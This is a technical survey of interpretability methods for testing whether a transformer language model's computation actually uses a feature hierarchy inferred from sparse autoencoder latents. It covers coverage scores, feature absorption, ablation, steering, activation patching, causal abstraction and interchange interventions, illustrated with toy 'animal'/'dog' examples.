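# Interventional tests of whether a neural network's computation uses an inferred feature hierarchy

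## Features, sparse dictionaries and parent-child relations

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. One common method breaks the network's internal activity into features, such as "this text mentions an animal" or "this text mentions a dog". These features often form a hierarchy, with broad ones above their special cases. Researchers can infer a hierarchy by recording which features occur together, but to find out whether the network's later computation uses it, they have to remove, add or swap a feature while the network runs and measure what changes.

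### Activations, the residual stream and logits

The networks in these experiments are mostly transformer language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information between token positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. The numbers the network computes during a run are called its activations.

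Each position has one running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads from it, meaning that the layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights to get its own input, and then adds its output back in. At any depth the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The layers have no other channel to one another. An experimenter who changes the residual stream at layer 10 changes the input of every layer after it, and the change persists unless some later layer removes it. (Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do clear out earlier contents.)

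After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: if token $t$ has logit $z_t$, then

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

The softmax denominator is the same for every token, so the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If "dog" has a logit of 5 and "cat" a logit of 3, "dog" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "cat", regardless of the other tokens' logits. This is useful for work on hierarchies because an edit that raises both logits by the same amount leaves the ratio of the probabilities unchanged.

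### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Most of the work on hierarchies assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that the activation vector reaches further along the "dog" direction when the evidence for a dog is stronger. On this view an activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write it as

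$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ its strength on this input and $\mathbf{b}$ a constant offset.

Single neurons, the individual coordinates of $\mathbf{x}$, are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. A high-dimensional space has room for a great many such directions, and their overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are present at once.

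### The sparse autoencoder

To recover the directions, researchers train a second, much simpler network on the activations of the first. This is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_d .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ belongs to one unit of the dictionary, called a latent, which fires when its entry is above zero. The encoder determines whether and how strongly latent $i$ fires. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Many papers also call latents "features", but this section distinguishes the two because a latent can fail to fire on inputs where the feature it seems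 to track is clearly present.

Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes fewer latents fire and the reconstruction less accurate. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each input. The dictionary usually has far more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors.

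This loss does not depend on what the network does with $\mathbf{x}$ afterward. Bricken and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because downstream effects can then be used to check the latents. But it also means that a latent is learned to help reconstruct activations, and its causal role is initially unknown.

### Parents and children

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, define a hierarchy by implication, where the parent feature is present whenever the child feature is. "Animal" is the parent of "dog" and "cat" because all dogs and cats are animals. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, also include relations other than "is a kind of", such as "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis". They let a child have several parents, so a hierarchy need not be a tree.

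If features are directions, there is a natural guess about how a child's vector relates to its parent's. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, write the child as the parent plus a refinement. For the running example,

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{dog}} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dog}\mid\text{animal}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{cat}} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{cat}\mid\text{animal}}.$$

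Subtracting the cat vector from the dog vector cancels the animal component they share. The difference distinguishes dogs from cats but doesn't indicate whether an animal is present.

A hierarchy of latents can be imposed or post-hoc. In an imposed hierarchy, researchers build the parent-child links into the dictionary's architecture or training loss. For example, Muchane and colleagues attach a small sub-dictionary to each parent latent. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train nested dictionaries in which the early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. For a post-hoc hierarchy, researchers look for links in a trained dictionary that has none built in, by comparing decoder directions, the texts on which latents fire most strongly, or how often latents fire together.

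That last comparison usually comes down to activation coverage, the share of a child latent's firings on which the parent latent also fires:

$$\mathrm{cov}(p,c) = \frac{\#\{\mathbf{x} : f_p(\mathbf{x})>0 \text{ and } f_c(\mathbf{x})>0\}}{\#\{\mathbf{x} : f_c(\mathbf{x})>0\}} .$$

Suppose the "dog" latent fires on 200 tokens in some text, the "animal" latent on 1,000, and both together on 190. The coverage of "dog" by "animal" is then 190/200, or 0.95, and the coverage of "animal" by "dog" is 190/1,000, or 0.19. With a threshold of 0.9, "animal" qualifies as the parent of "dog", but not the reverse. If an imposed hierarchy lets a child latent fire only when its parent does, coverage is 1 by construction and provides no information about the network.

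Even in a post-hoc hierarchy, a high coverage score does not guarantee a meaningful parent-child relation. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a latent that fired on 20% of their test tokens and had no meaning they could identify. It perfectly covered most of the rarer, interpretable latents, so the formula made it their parent. A latent for expressions of time ("weekdays", "morning") also perfectly covered a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it fired faintly on those words and the formula counts any value above zero. Cao and colleagues conclude that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child pair.

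Even "necessary" is too strong for latents, as opposed to features, because two things happen to hierarchies inside a sparse dictionary. The first is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384.

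In feature absorption, a child latent incorporates its parent's direction, so the parent latent does not fire on that child. For example, the "dog" latent adds both the "animal" and "dog" directions to the reconstruction, and the "animal" latent fires on every animal except dogs. This lowers the training loss, as Chanin and colleagues proved for a simple case, because one latent fires instead of two and the reconstruction is just as good.

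(Usage varies. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, applies the word to a parent and its children collapsing into one shared direction.)

After absorption, the coverage of "dog" by "animal" drops toward zero, even though every dog is still an animal. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent, so a search by coverage would miss the relation between those two latents.

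### Ablation, steering and swapping

An intervention replaces the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at some layer with an edited vector $\mathbf{x}'$ and runs the rest of the network from there, without changing the weights.

Ablation removes something. To ablate a latent, the experimenter subtracts its contribution,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

and leaves the remainder of $\mathbf{x}$ alone, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Any change downstream is then due to that one contribution. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used this to test predictions that they had made from the weights alone. In two open language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they picked 100 latents per layer whose decoder directions pointed toward a coherent group of output tokens. They ablated each one and measured the logit of its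 top token. For comparison they ablated another latent of matched size that fired at the same position but had no such group. The chosen latent moved the logit more in 88 to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model. Without the comparison the result would mean much less, since removing any sizeable vector disturbs the output somewhat.

One can also ablate a direction, by removing the whole component of $\mathbf{x}$ that lies along it:

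$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d} \quad \text{for a } \mathbf{d} \text{ of length 1.}$$

The two operations can lead to opposite conclusions. If the "dog" latent has absorbed "animal", ablating the "animal" latent on a sentence about a dog does nothing, because $f_{\text{animal}}(\mathbf{x})$ is already zero. Ablating the "animal" direction still removes the animal component, whichever latent supplied it. A common variant of either operation uses the average value over a dataset instead of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning.

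Steering adds a scaled vector to the activation, giving $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Fixing a latent at a chosen value $\alpha$ is nearly the same, since it adds $(\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$.

Swapping replaces one content with another. In the simplest form, activation patching, the experimenter saves an activation from one run and writes it into a second. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the network on "The Louvre is in", then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with some of the saved activations patched in, and measures the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, patching doesn't test anything they share. A narrower swap replaces a single component of the sentence's activation and keeps the rest, for example by subtracting $\mathbf{v}_{\text{dog}}$ and adding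 $\mathbf{v}_{\text{cat}}$.

These operations support different conclusions. If ablating a component breaks a behaviour, the component was necessary for that behaviour on those inputs. If adding it, or patching it in from another run, produces the behaviour where it was absent, the component was sufficient there. Neither implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits in which an output depends on components A and B. In the first, the output needs both, so removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. In the second, either component is enough, so removing A has no effect while B is still there, but restoring A alone brings the output back. An ablation without effect may therefore mean that the component does nothing, or that something else has the same effect.

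*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that the two tests can give very different results even when the right answer is known. Bal trained dictionaries on a toy network that represented 22 known features. In a degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 had a latent whose decoder direction matched the feature closely but which never fired when the feature was present. The same was true of 2 features in a well-trained dictionary. A researcher who compared only directions would have counted all of these features as found. Ablating such a latent when its feature is present changes nothing, because the latent is inactive, but steering along its decoder direction still worked well for some of the features.

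### From firing together to computing with

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks by the evidence they require. Evidence that A correlates with B is not enough to show that changing A changes B. Activation coverage and any tree that appears in a plot of the vectors are only evidence of correlation.

Such trees call for caution because we would expect a hierarchy in the vectors whether or not the network has any mechanism for handling parent-child relations. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, also tend to occur near each other in text. From this they prove, under mild conditions, that the main axes of variation among word vectors will separate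 broad branches first (animals from plants) and finer ones later (birds from fish). They confirmed the pattern in word2vec, a simple method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence statistics and has no later layers that could use a hierarchy, and then found it in the unembedding vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

A coverage of 0.95 between "animal" and "dog" describes when the two latents fire. It doesn't show whether later layers process a dog as an animal with something added. Testing that requires changing the animal part and observing how the network's processing of the dog changes.

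## What a network that uses the hierarchy should do under intervention

The statement "the network uses the hierarchy" combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. A toy network small enough to check by hand shows how these claims differ and why only an intervention can test them.

### Two read-outs that agree on all the data

Suppose that some layer of a network has a direction $\mathbf{p}$ for the parent "animal" and a direction $\mathbf{r}_i$ for each child $i$ (dog, cat, horse and so on). All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. When the input mentions child $i$, the activation is $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{r}_i$. When it mentions no animal, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{0}$. (In a real model $\mathbf{p}$ is not given, and researchers have to define and estimate it.)

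The later layers have to output 1 for an animal and 0 otherwise. Two read-outs that do this are

$$A(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}, \qquad B(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(2\,\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} - 1).$$

Reader A measures the component of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{p}$. Reader B doesn't use $\mathbf{p}$ and instead sums the outputs of separate detectors, one for each child. For a dog, $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}\cdot\mathbf{x} = 1$, so the dog detector outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$, every other detector outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$, and the sum is 1. With no animal, all the detectors output 0.

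The activations are the same in both networks, because the read-outs come after them. Any statistic of the activations is therefore the same, including the angles between directions and the coverage of "dog" by "animal", which is 1. A probe (a classifier trained to extract a property from activations) would detect "animal" perfectly in both. Both networks also give the same output on every input.

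If we remove $\mathbf{p}$ from the activation for a dog, leaving $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$, Reader A gives 0 and Reader B still gives 1. If we remove $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$ instead, leaving $\mathbf{p}$, Reader A gives 1 and Reader B gives 0. Adding the directions one at a time to an activation of $\mathbf{0}$ also distinguishes the readers. The table below includes two more read-outs, one that takes the larger of $A(\mathbf{x})$ and $B(\mathbf{x})$ and one that takes the smaller.

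| Read-out | Animal | No animal | Animal, $\mathbf{p}$ removed | Animal, $\mathbf{r}_i$ removed | No animal, $\mathbf{p}$ added | No animal, $\mathbf{r}_i$ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four read-outs give the same output on the data. In the "larger" read-out, either component alone is enough, so ablating only $\mathbf{p}$ would not reveal that the network uses it.

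The table covers interventions on directions, and ablating latents can give a different result. A sparse autoencoder trained on these activations would probably show feature absorption, with one latent per child, each with decoder direction $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}_i)/\sqrt{2}$. Ablating the "dog" latent would then remove the whole activation, and both readers would output 0.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier example of this kind. Its network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three hidden units, which hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the second unit. A probe recovers $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, but that unit has a weight of zero in the output, so changing it does not change the output. The two-reader example differs in that the activation has two perfectly informative parts, and the question is which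 one the network reads.

### Gated and ungated child features

The parent may also matter for what later layers compute about the child. Suppose a later layer has its own feature for child $i$. It could take either of two forms:

$$G_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} - 1), \qquad U_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

The parent gates $G_i$, so $G_i$ fires only when both the parent and child components are present, whereas $U_i$ requires only the child component. Their outputs are identical on the data. For a dog, the gated dog feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$ and the ungated one is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$. On all other inputs, both are 0.

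Removing $\mathbf{p}$ from the dog activation changes the gated feature to $\mathrm{ReLU}(0+1-1) = 0$ but leaves the ungated feature at 1, and the dog component is unchanged in both cases. Either kind of child feature can exist alongside Reader A or Reader B, so finding that the network reads the parent for its "animal" output does not show whether its later "dog" feature depends on the parent.

In the gated version, adding too much of the parent switches on dog, cat and horse all at once. With $2\mathbf{p}$ in place of $\mathbf{0}$, every gated child feature becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2+0-1) = 1$. The extra parent component has only pushed each feature over its threshold, but an experimenter might conclude that the parent direction contains information about all the children.

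In trained models, researchers can measure such dependence between latents. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat the latents of dictionaries at different layers as parts of the network's computation. For a latent with activation $a$ and any quantity $m$ that the network computes later, they define the effect of switching the latent off as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(\mathbf{x}\mid a = 0) - m(\mathbf{x}).$$

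Let $m$ be the activation of a later child latent and $a$ the activation of an earlier parent latent. If intervening on $a$ has a clearly negative effect on $m$, this indicates gating. A dictionary has too many pairs of latents to test one by one, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients, multiplying the slope of $m$ with respect to $a$ by the change in $a$. They report that the estimates are accurate for most latents but underestimate effects in the earliest layers.

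In the toy case, the shortcut gives the right answer for the gated child, $-1$, but fails when $\mathbf{r}_i$ is added to an input with no animal. Reader B's detector is then below its threshold, where the slope is zero, so the shortcut estimates an effect of 0 when the true effect is 1. Marks and colleagues also use a slower method that averages the slope over ten points between the old value and the new one, which correctly gives 1 here.

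### Four claims and what each predicts

A network that used the hierarchy might satisfy any of the following claims.

| Claim | Intervention | Predicted result | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers read a shared parent direction | Remove $\mathbf{p}$ from an animal; add $\mathbf{p}$ where there is no animal | The parent-level output falls or rises by a similar amount for every child | Neither change affects the output, or only some children show an effect |
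| Parent changes leave child contrasts alone | Remove or add $\mathbf{p}$ with a child present | The relative probability of "dog" and "cat" stays the same | The relative probability moves |
| Child features downstream depend on the parent | Remove $\mathbf{p}$ and keep $\mathbf{r}_i$ | The later child feature weakens | The later child feature keeps its strength |
| Child changes leave the parent-level output alone | Remove $\mathbf{r}_i$ and keep $\mathbf{p}$; swap $\mathbf{r}_i$ for $\mathbf{r}_j$ | The parent-level output stays the same | The parent-level output changes |

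Reader A satisfies the first and last claims, and Reader B satisfies neither. Removing $\mathbf{p}$ switches off the "smaller" read-out for every child, as the first claim predicts, but removing $\mathbf{r}_i$ also switches it off, so it fails the last claim.

The "shared" part of the first claim needs its own test. An "animal" direction estimated from dogs and cats should also work for interventions on horses. If it doesn't, the network may have a separate "animal" signal for each child, or the estimate may include something particular to dogs and cats.

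For the last claim, removing the child component is a stricter test than swapping it. Replacing $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$ with $\mathbf{r}_{\text{cat}}$ turns the dog activation into an ordinary cat activation, for which both readers give 1. A sibling swap that leaves "animal" intact therefore rules out only a network that fails to recognise cats as animals, and does not show that the network has a parent-level read-out.

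The second and third claims can contradict each other. Suppose the logit of each child's name is twice its gated feature, $z_i = 2G_i$. On a dog input, "dog" has a logit of 2 and "cat" a logit of 0, so "dog" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable. Removing $\mathbf{p}$ sets both features to 0, which makes the two names equally probable. The third claim then holds, so the second fails. With ungated features, the ratio would stay at 7.4 and the third claim would fail instead. A network could satisfy both claims only if the child contrast reached the output through a route that bypassed the gated features.

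Increasing the parent component doesn't change the contrast, even in the gated network. If the dog activation has a parent component of $\alpha$ instead of 1, then for $\alpha \geq 1$ the dog feature is $\alpha$ and the cat feature is $\alpha - 1$. The difference is still 1, so the ratio stays at 7.4. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the dog feature is $\alpha$ and the cat feature is 0, so the contrast shrinks as $\alpha$ falls. An experiment that only steers toward "animal" could therefore show stable child contrasts and fail to detect the gating.

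### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The claims in the table informally apply the theory of causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to implement a simpler algorithm. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the others. The neural network and the proposed algorithm are both causal models, but the network has thousands of variables and the algorithm has only a few.

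For Reader A the algorithm could have a variable $P$ (animal or not), a variable $C$ (which child, or none) and an output $Y = P$. An alignment assigns part of the network to each variable. Here $P$ corresponds to the component along $\mathbf{p}$, and $C$ to the components along all the $\mathbf{r}_i$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, then require that

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{I})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}\big).$$

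$\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $I$ is an intervention on the network. "Solve" means running a model to get the values of all its variables. The function $\omega$ translates the intervention into one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's values. The condition is that intervening on the network and translating the resulting values gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. It must hold for every intervention that has a translation, so agreement on ordinary inputs covers only the special case in which the intervention sets just the input.

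The usual way to test this is the interchange intervention, which patches activations from one input (the source) into the network's run on another (the base) and compares the output with the one the hypothesized algorithm predicted in advance. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network is hypothesized to add its first two numbers and then add the third. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6, and the first two numbers of the source input (4, 5, 6) sum to 9. Patching the activations thought to encode that 9 into the base run should therefore give $9 + 3 = 12$. If the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for this and every other pair of inputs, the patched location plays the role of the intermediate sum.

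In the toy case, the base is a dog and the source is a sentence with no animal. Interchanging only the component along $\mathbf{p}$ gives

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}} + \big(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}\big)\,\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}.$$

The algorithm $Y = P$ predicts 0. Reader A gives 0 and Reader B gives 1, so Reader B doesn't implement this algorithm. (It does implement another one, in which $Y$ is 1 whenever $C$ is any child.)

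Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchanges on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The score depends heavily on which pairs of inputs they choose. If half of the inputs mention an animal and the pairs are random, Reader B fails whenever exactly one of the two inputs mentions an animal, so it scores 50%. If every input mentions an animal, Reader B scores 100%, the same as Reader A. Testing a parent direction therefore requires source inputs from outside the family.

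The technique was first applied to parent and child words. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, and one sentence's word was a special case of the other's. For example, "The children are not holding plants" implies that they are not holding flowers, but the reverse doesn't follow. The hypothesised algorithm stores which word is more general and reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not".

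Probes detected the stored relation at 34 of the 36 locations examined. The team then chose one promising location and ran about 7 million interchanges there, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. They found subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which BERT behaved as the algorithm predicted on every pair. If the interchanges had random effects, the expected number of subsets larger than 20 would be below $10^{-8}$.

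The match isn't due to chance, but it covers few examples. The largest subset contains less than 4% of them and only 13 of the 69 distinct child words. Larger subsets may exist, because the search was greedy and covered only one location thoroughly. The interchanges also replaced whole vectors, which hold everything BERT has computed about a word at that point. They therefore support the claim that BERT uses the relation between the two words, but they don't show that it has a separate parent component.

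Researchers must identify a direction before they can interchange it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions whose interchange produces the outputs that the hypothesized algorithm predicts.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a perfect alignment always exists if the map from activations to variables can be arbitrarily complex. With non-linear maps, its experiments reached over 80% accuracy on randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem. A finding that a network implements a hierarchy therefore depends on an assumption about how the network represents features, in this case as directions.

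### The objection that edited activations never occur

Removing $\mathbf{p}$ leaves only $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$, which would represent a dog that is not an animal. No input produces this activation, so critics object that a network's response to it may have little to do with how the network works on real inputs.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) develop the objection for edited inputs in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. The model never saw the mask in this training, so its answer depends largely on its starting weights and other chance factors in training. The same applies to $\mathbf{r}_{\text{dog}}$. Training on the data does not favor Reader A over Reader B, and a different random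 seed might produce the other one.

One reply is that every test of the hierarchy must use such states, because the two readers give the same output on every natural activation. A hierarchy consists of a missing combination. Some animals are not dogs, but every dog is an animal, so a dog that is not an animal never occurs. To separate the parent's effect from the child's, an experimenter has to create that combination. Both of its values occur naturally, a parent component of 0 in non-animals and a dog component of 1 in dogs, but never together.

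Hase and colleagues also point out that, for one particular trained model, there is no ambiguity about what caused the output to change, because the experimenter changed only one thing. They consider training models on edited inputs a good remedy, and it reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. But retraining produces a different model, so it can't show how an existing network computes "animal." The random seed is not a problem for this question either, because the aim is to find out which read-out this network learned.

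The reply is weaker when the edit activates parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call these parts a hidden pathway. In their example, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. Adding the average difference between class A and class B activations to a class B activation changes the output to A, as expected if the difference vector represented the class. But for one of the two class B activations, the change comes entirely from the third unit, which is never active on natural inputs from either class.

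A similar unit could make Reader B look as if it needed the parent:

$$B'(\mathbf{x}) = B(\mathbf{x}) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big).$$

The extra term is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1-\tfrac12) = 0$ on an animal and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\tfrac12) = 0$ with no animal, so it is zero on all the data. Removing $\mathbf{p}$ from a dog's representation raises the term to $\tfrac12$, and the output drops from 1 to 0. The network uses the parent in the sense that $\mathbf{p}$ keeps the extra term at zero on animals, but the child detectors produce the "animal" output on every real input. Grant and colleagues note that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim. Here the ablation supports "the output depends on $\mathbf{p}$" but not "the network normally gets its answer from $\mathbf{p}$".

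Two more measurements would help separate Reader A from $B'$. Adding $\mathbf{p}$ to a non-animal raises Reader A's output to 1 but leaves $B'$ at 0. Removing $\mathbf{p}$ gradually lowers Reader A's output in proportion to the amount removed, while $B'$ stays at 1 until half of $\mathbf{p}$ is gone. Small edits are generally safer because they stay closer to natural activations, though Grant and colleagues caution that reducing the distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

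Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a related problem with learned directions in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A direction can pass an interchange test by combining a part that varies with the input but has no effect on the output with a part that could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. In their toy network, an input $x$ produces the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third, so the network returns $x$. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, an interchange along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden activation from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\times2+1 = 5$. A correct direction would give the same output, but the network normally carries $x$ through the third number, which this interchange leaves unchanged.

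Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term and regard such effects as facts about how the network computes. They point out that the proposed test also classifies the obviously correct direction, $(0,0,1)$, as illusory. The test removes the part of a direction that the next weights map to zero and checks whether the effect survives. For $(0,0,1)$, the output then reaches only 1.8 instead of 5.

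Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from real models. In the MLP layers of GPT-2, the suspect directions achieved an interchange accuracy of at most 4.2%, on a task the model solves 91.6% of the time. They are right that the proposed test is flawed, but $(3,2,1)$ is still a state that no input produces, and we can't tell from the interchange which route real inputs take.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of a learned direction with that of interchanging the whole activation. The whole interchange involves no learning and transfers only what the network computed on the source. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example above, interchanging the whole activation raises the output by 4, while the parts along $(1,1,0)$, $(1,-1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ change it by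 $4$, $-4$ and $4$. So a part interchanged alone can have a large effect that another part would normally cancel.

This happens often. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz report that DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as interchanging the whole activation. They attribute most of the excess to a training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. An "animal" direction that changes the output more than the whole activation does should therefore not count as stronger evidence for a parent feature. An effect no larger than the whole activation's isn't sufficient evidence either, since the misleading direction in the toy network has an effect of 4, the same as the whole activation.

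## Parent vectors at the output layer

In a language model's final step, each logit is a dot product between the last activation and one row of the unembedding matrix, so anyone with the weights can calculate exactly how adding a parent vector would change the output. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) study this step in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They define the effect that adding a parent vector should have, derive a geometry from that definition, and look for that geometry in two open models.

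### The softmax split and the causal inner product

Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the context vector, which is the residual stream at the last token after the last layer, and let $\mathbf{u}_y$ be the unembedding of token $y$. The logit of $y$ is $\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{u}_y$, so adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to $\mathbf{c}$ changes it by $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}_y$. This multiplies the ratio of the probability of "dog" to that of "cat" by $\exp(\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_{\text{dog}}-\mathbf{u}_{\text{cat}}))$, regardless of the text that produced $\mathbf{c}$.

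The output probabilities don't determine the angles between unembedding vectors. For any invertible matrix $A$ and any origin $\mathbf{u}_0$, we can replace each unembedding $\mathbf{u}_y$ with $\mathbf{g}_y = A(\mathbf{u}_y - \mathbf{u}_0)$ and the context vector $\mathbf{c}$ with $A^{-\top}\mathbf{c}$. The matrix cancels in the dot product and the new origin shifts all logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. The angles can change, however, so whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the choice of $A$.

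Park and colleagues want concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, to have perpendicular directions. They call a dot product with this property a causal inner product. It also lets them treat context vectors and unembeddings as one space, because the direction that changes a concept when added to the context is then the direction in which words differ on that concept. They estimate it by whitening the unembeddings:

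$$\mathbf{g}_y = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{u})^{-1/2}\,(\mathbf{u}_y - \bar{\mathbf{u}}),$$

with the mean $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ and the covariance taken over the whole vocabulary. After whitening, the vocabulary has a variance of 1 along every direction. Despite the name, computing this inner product involves no intervention.

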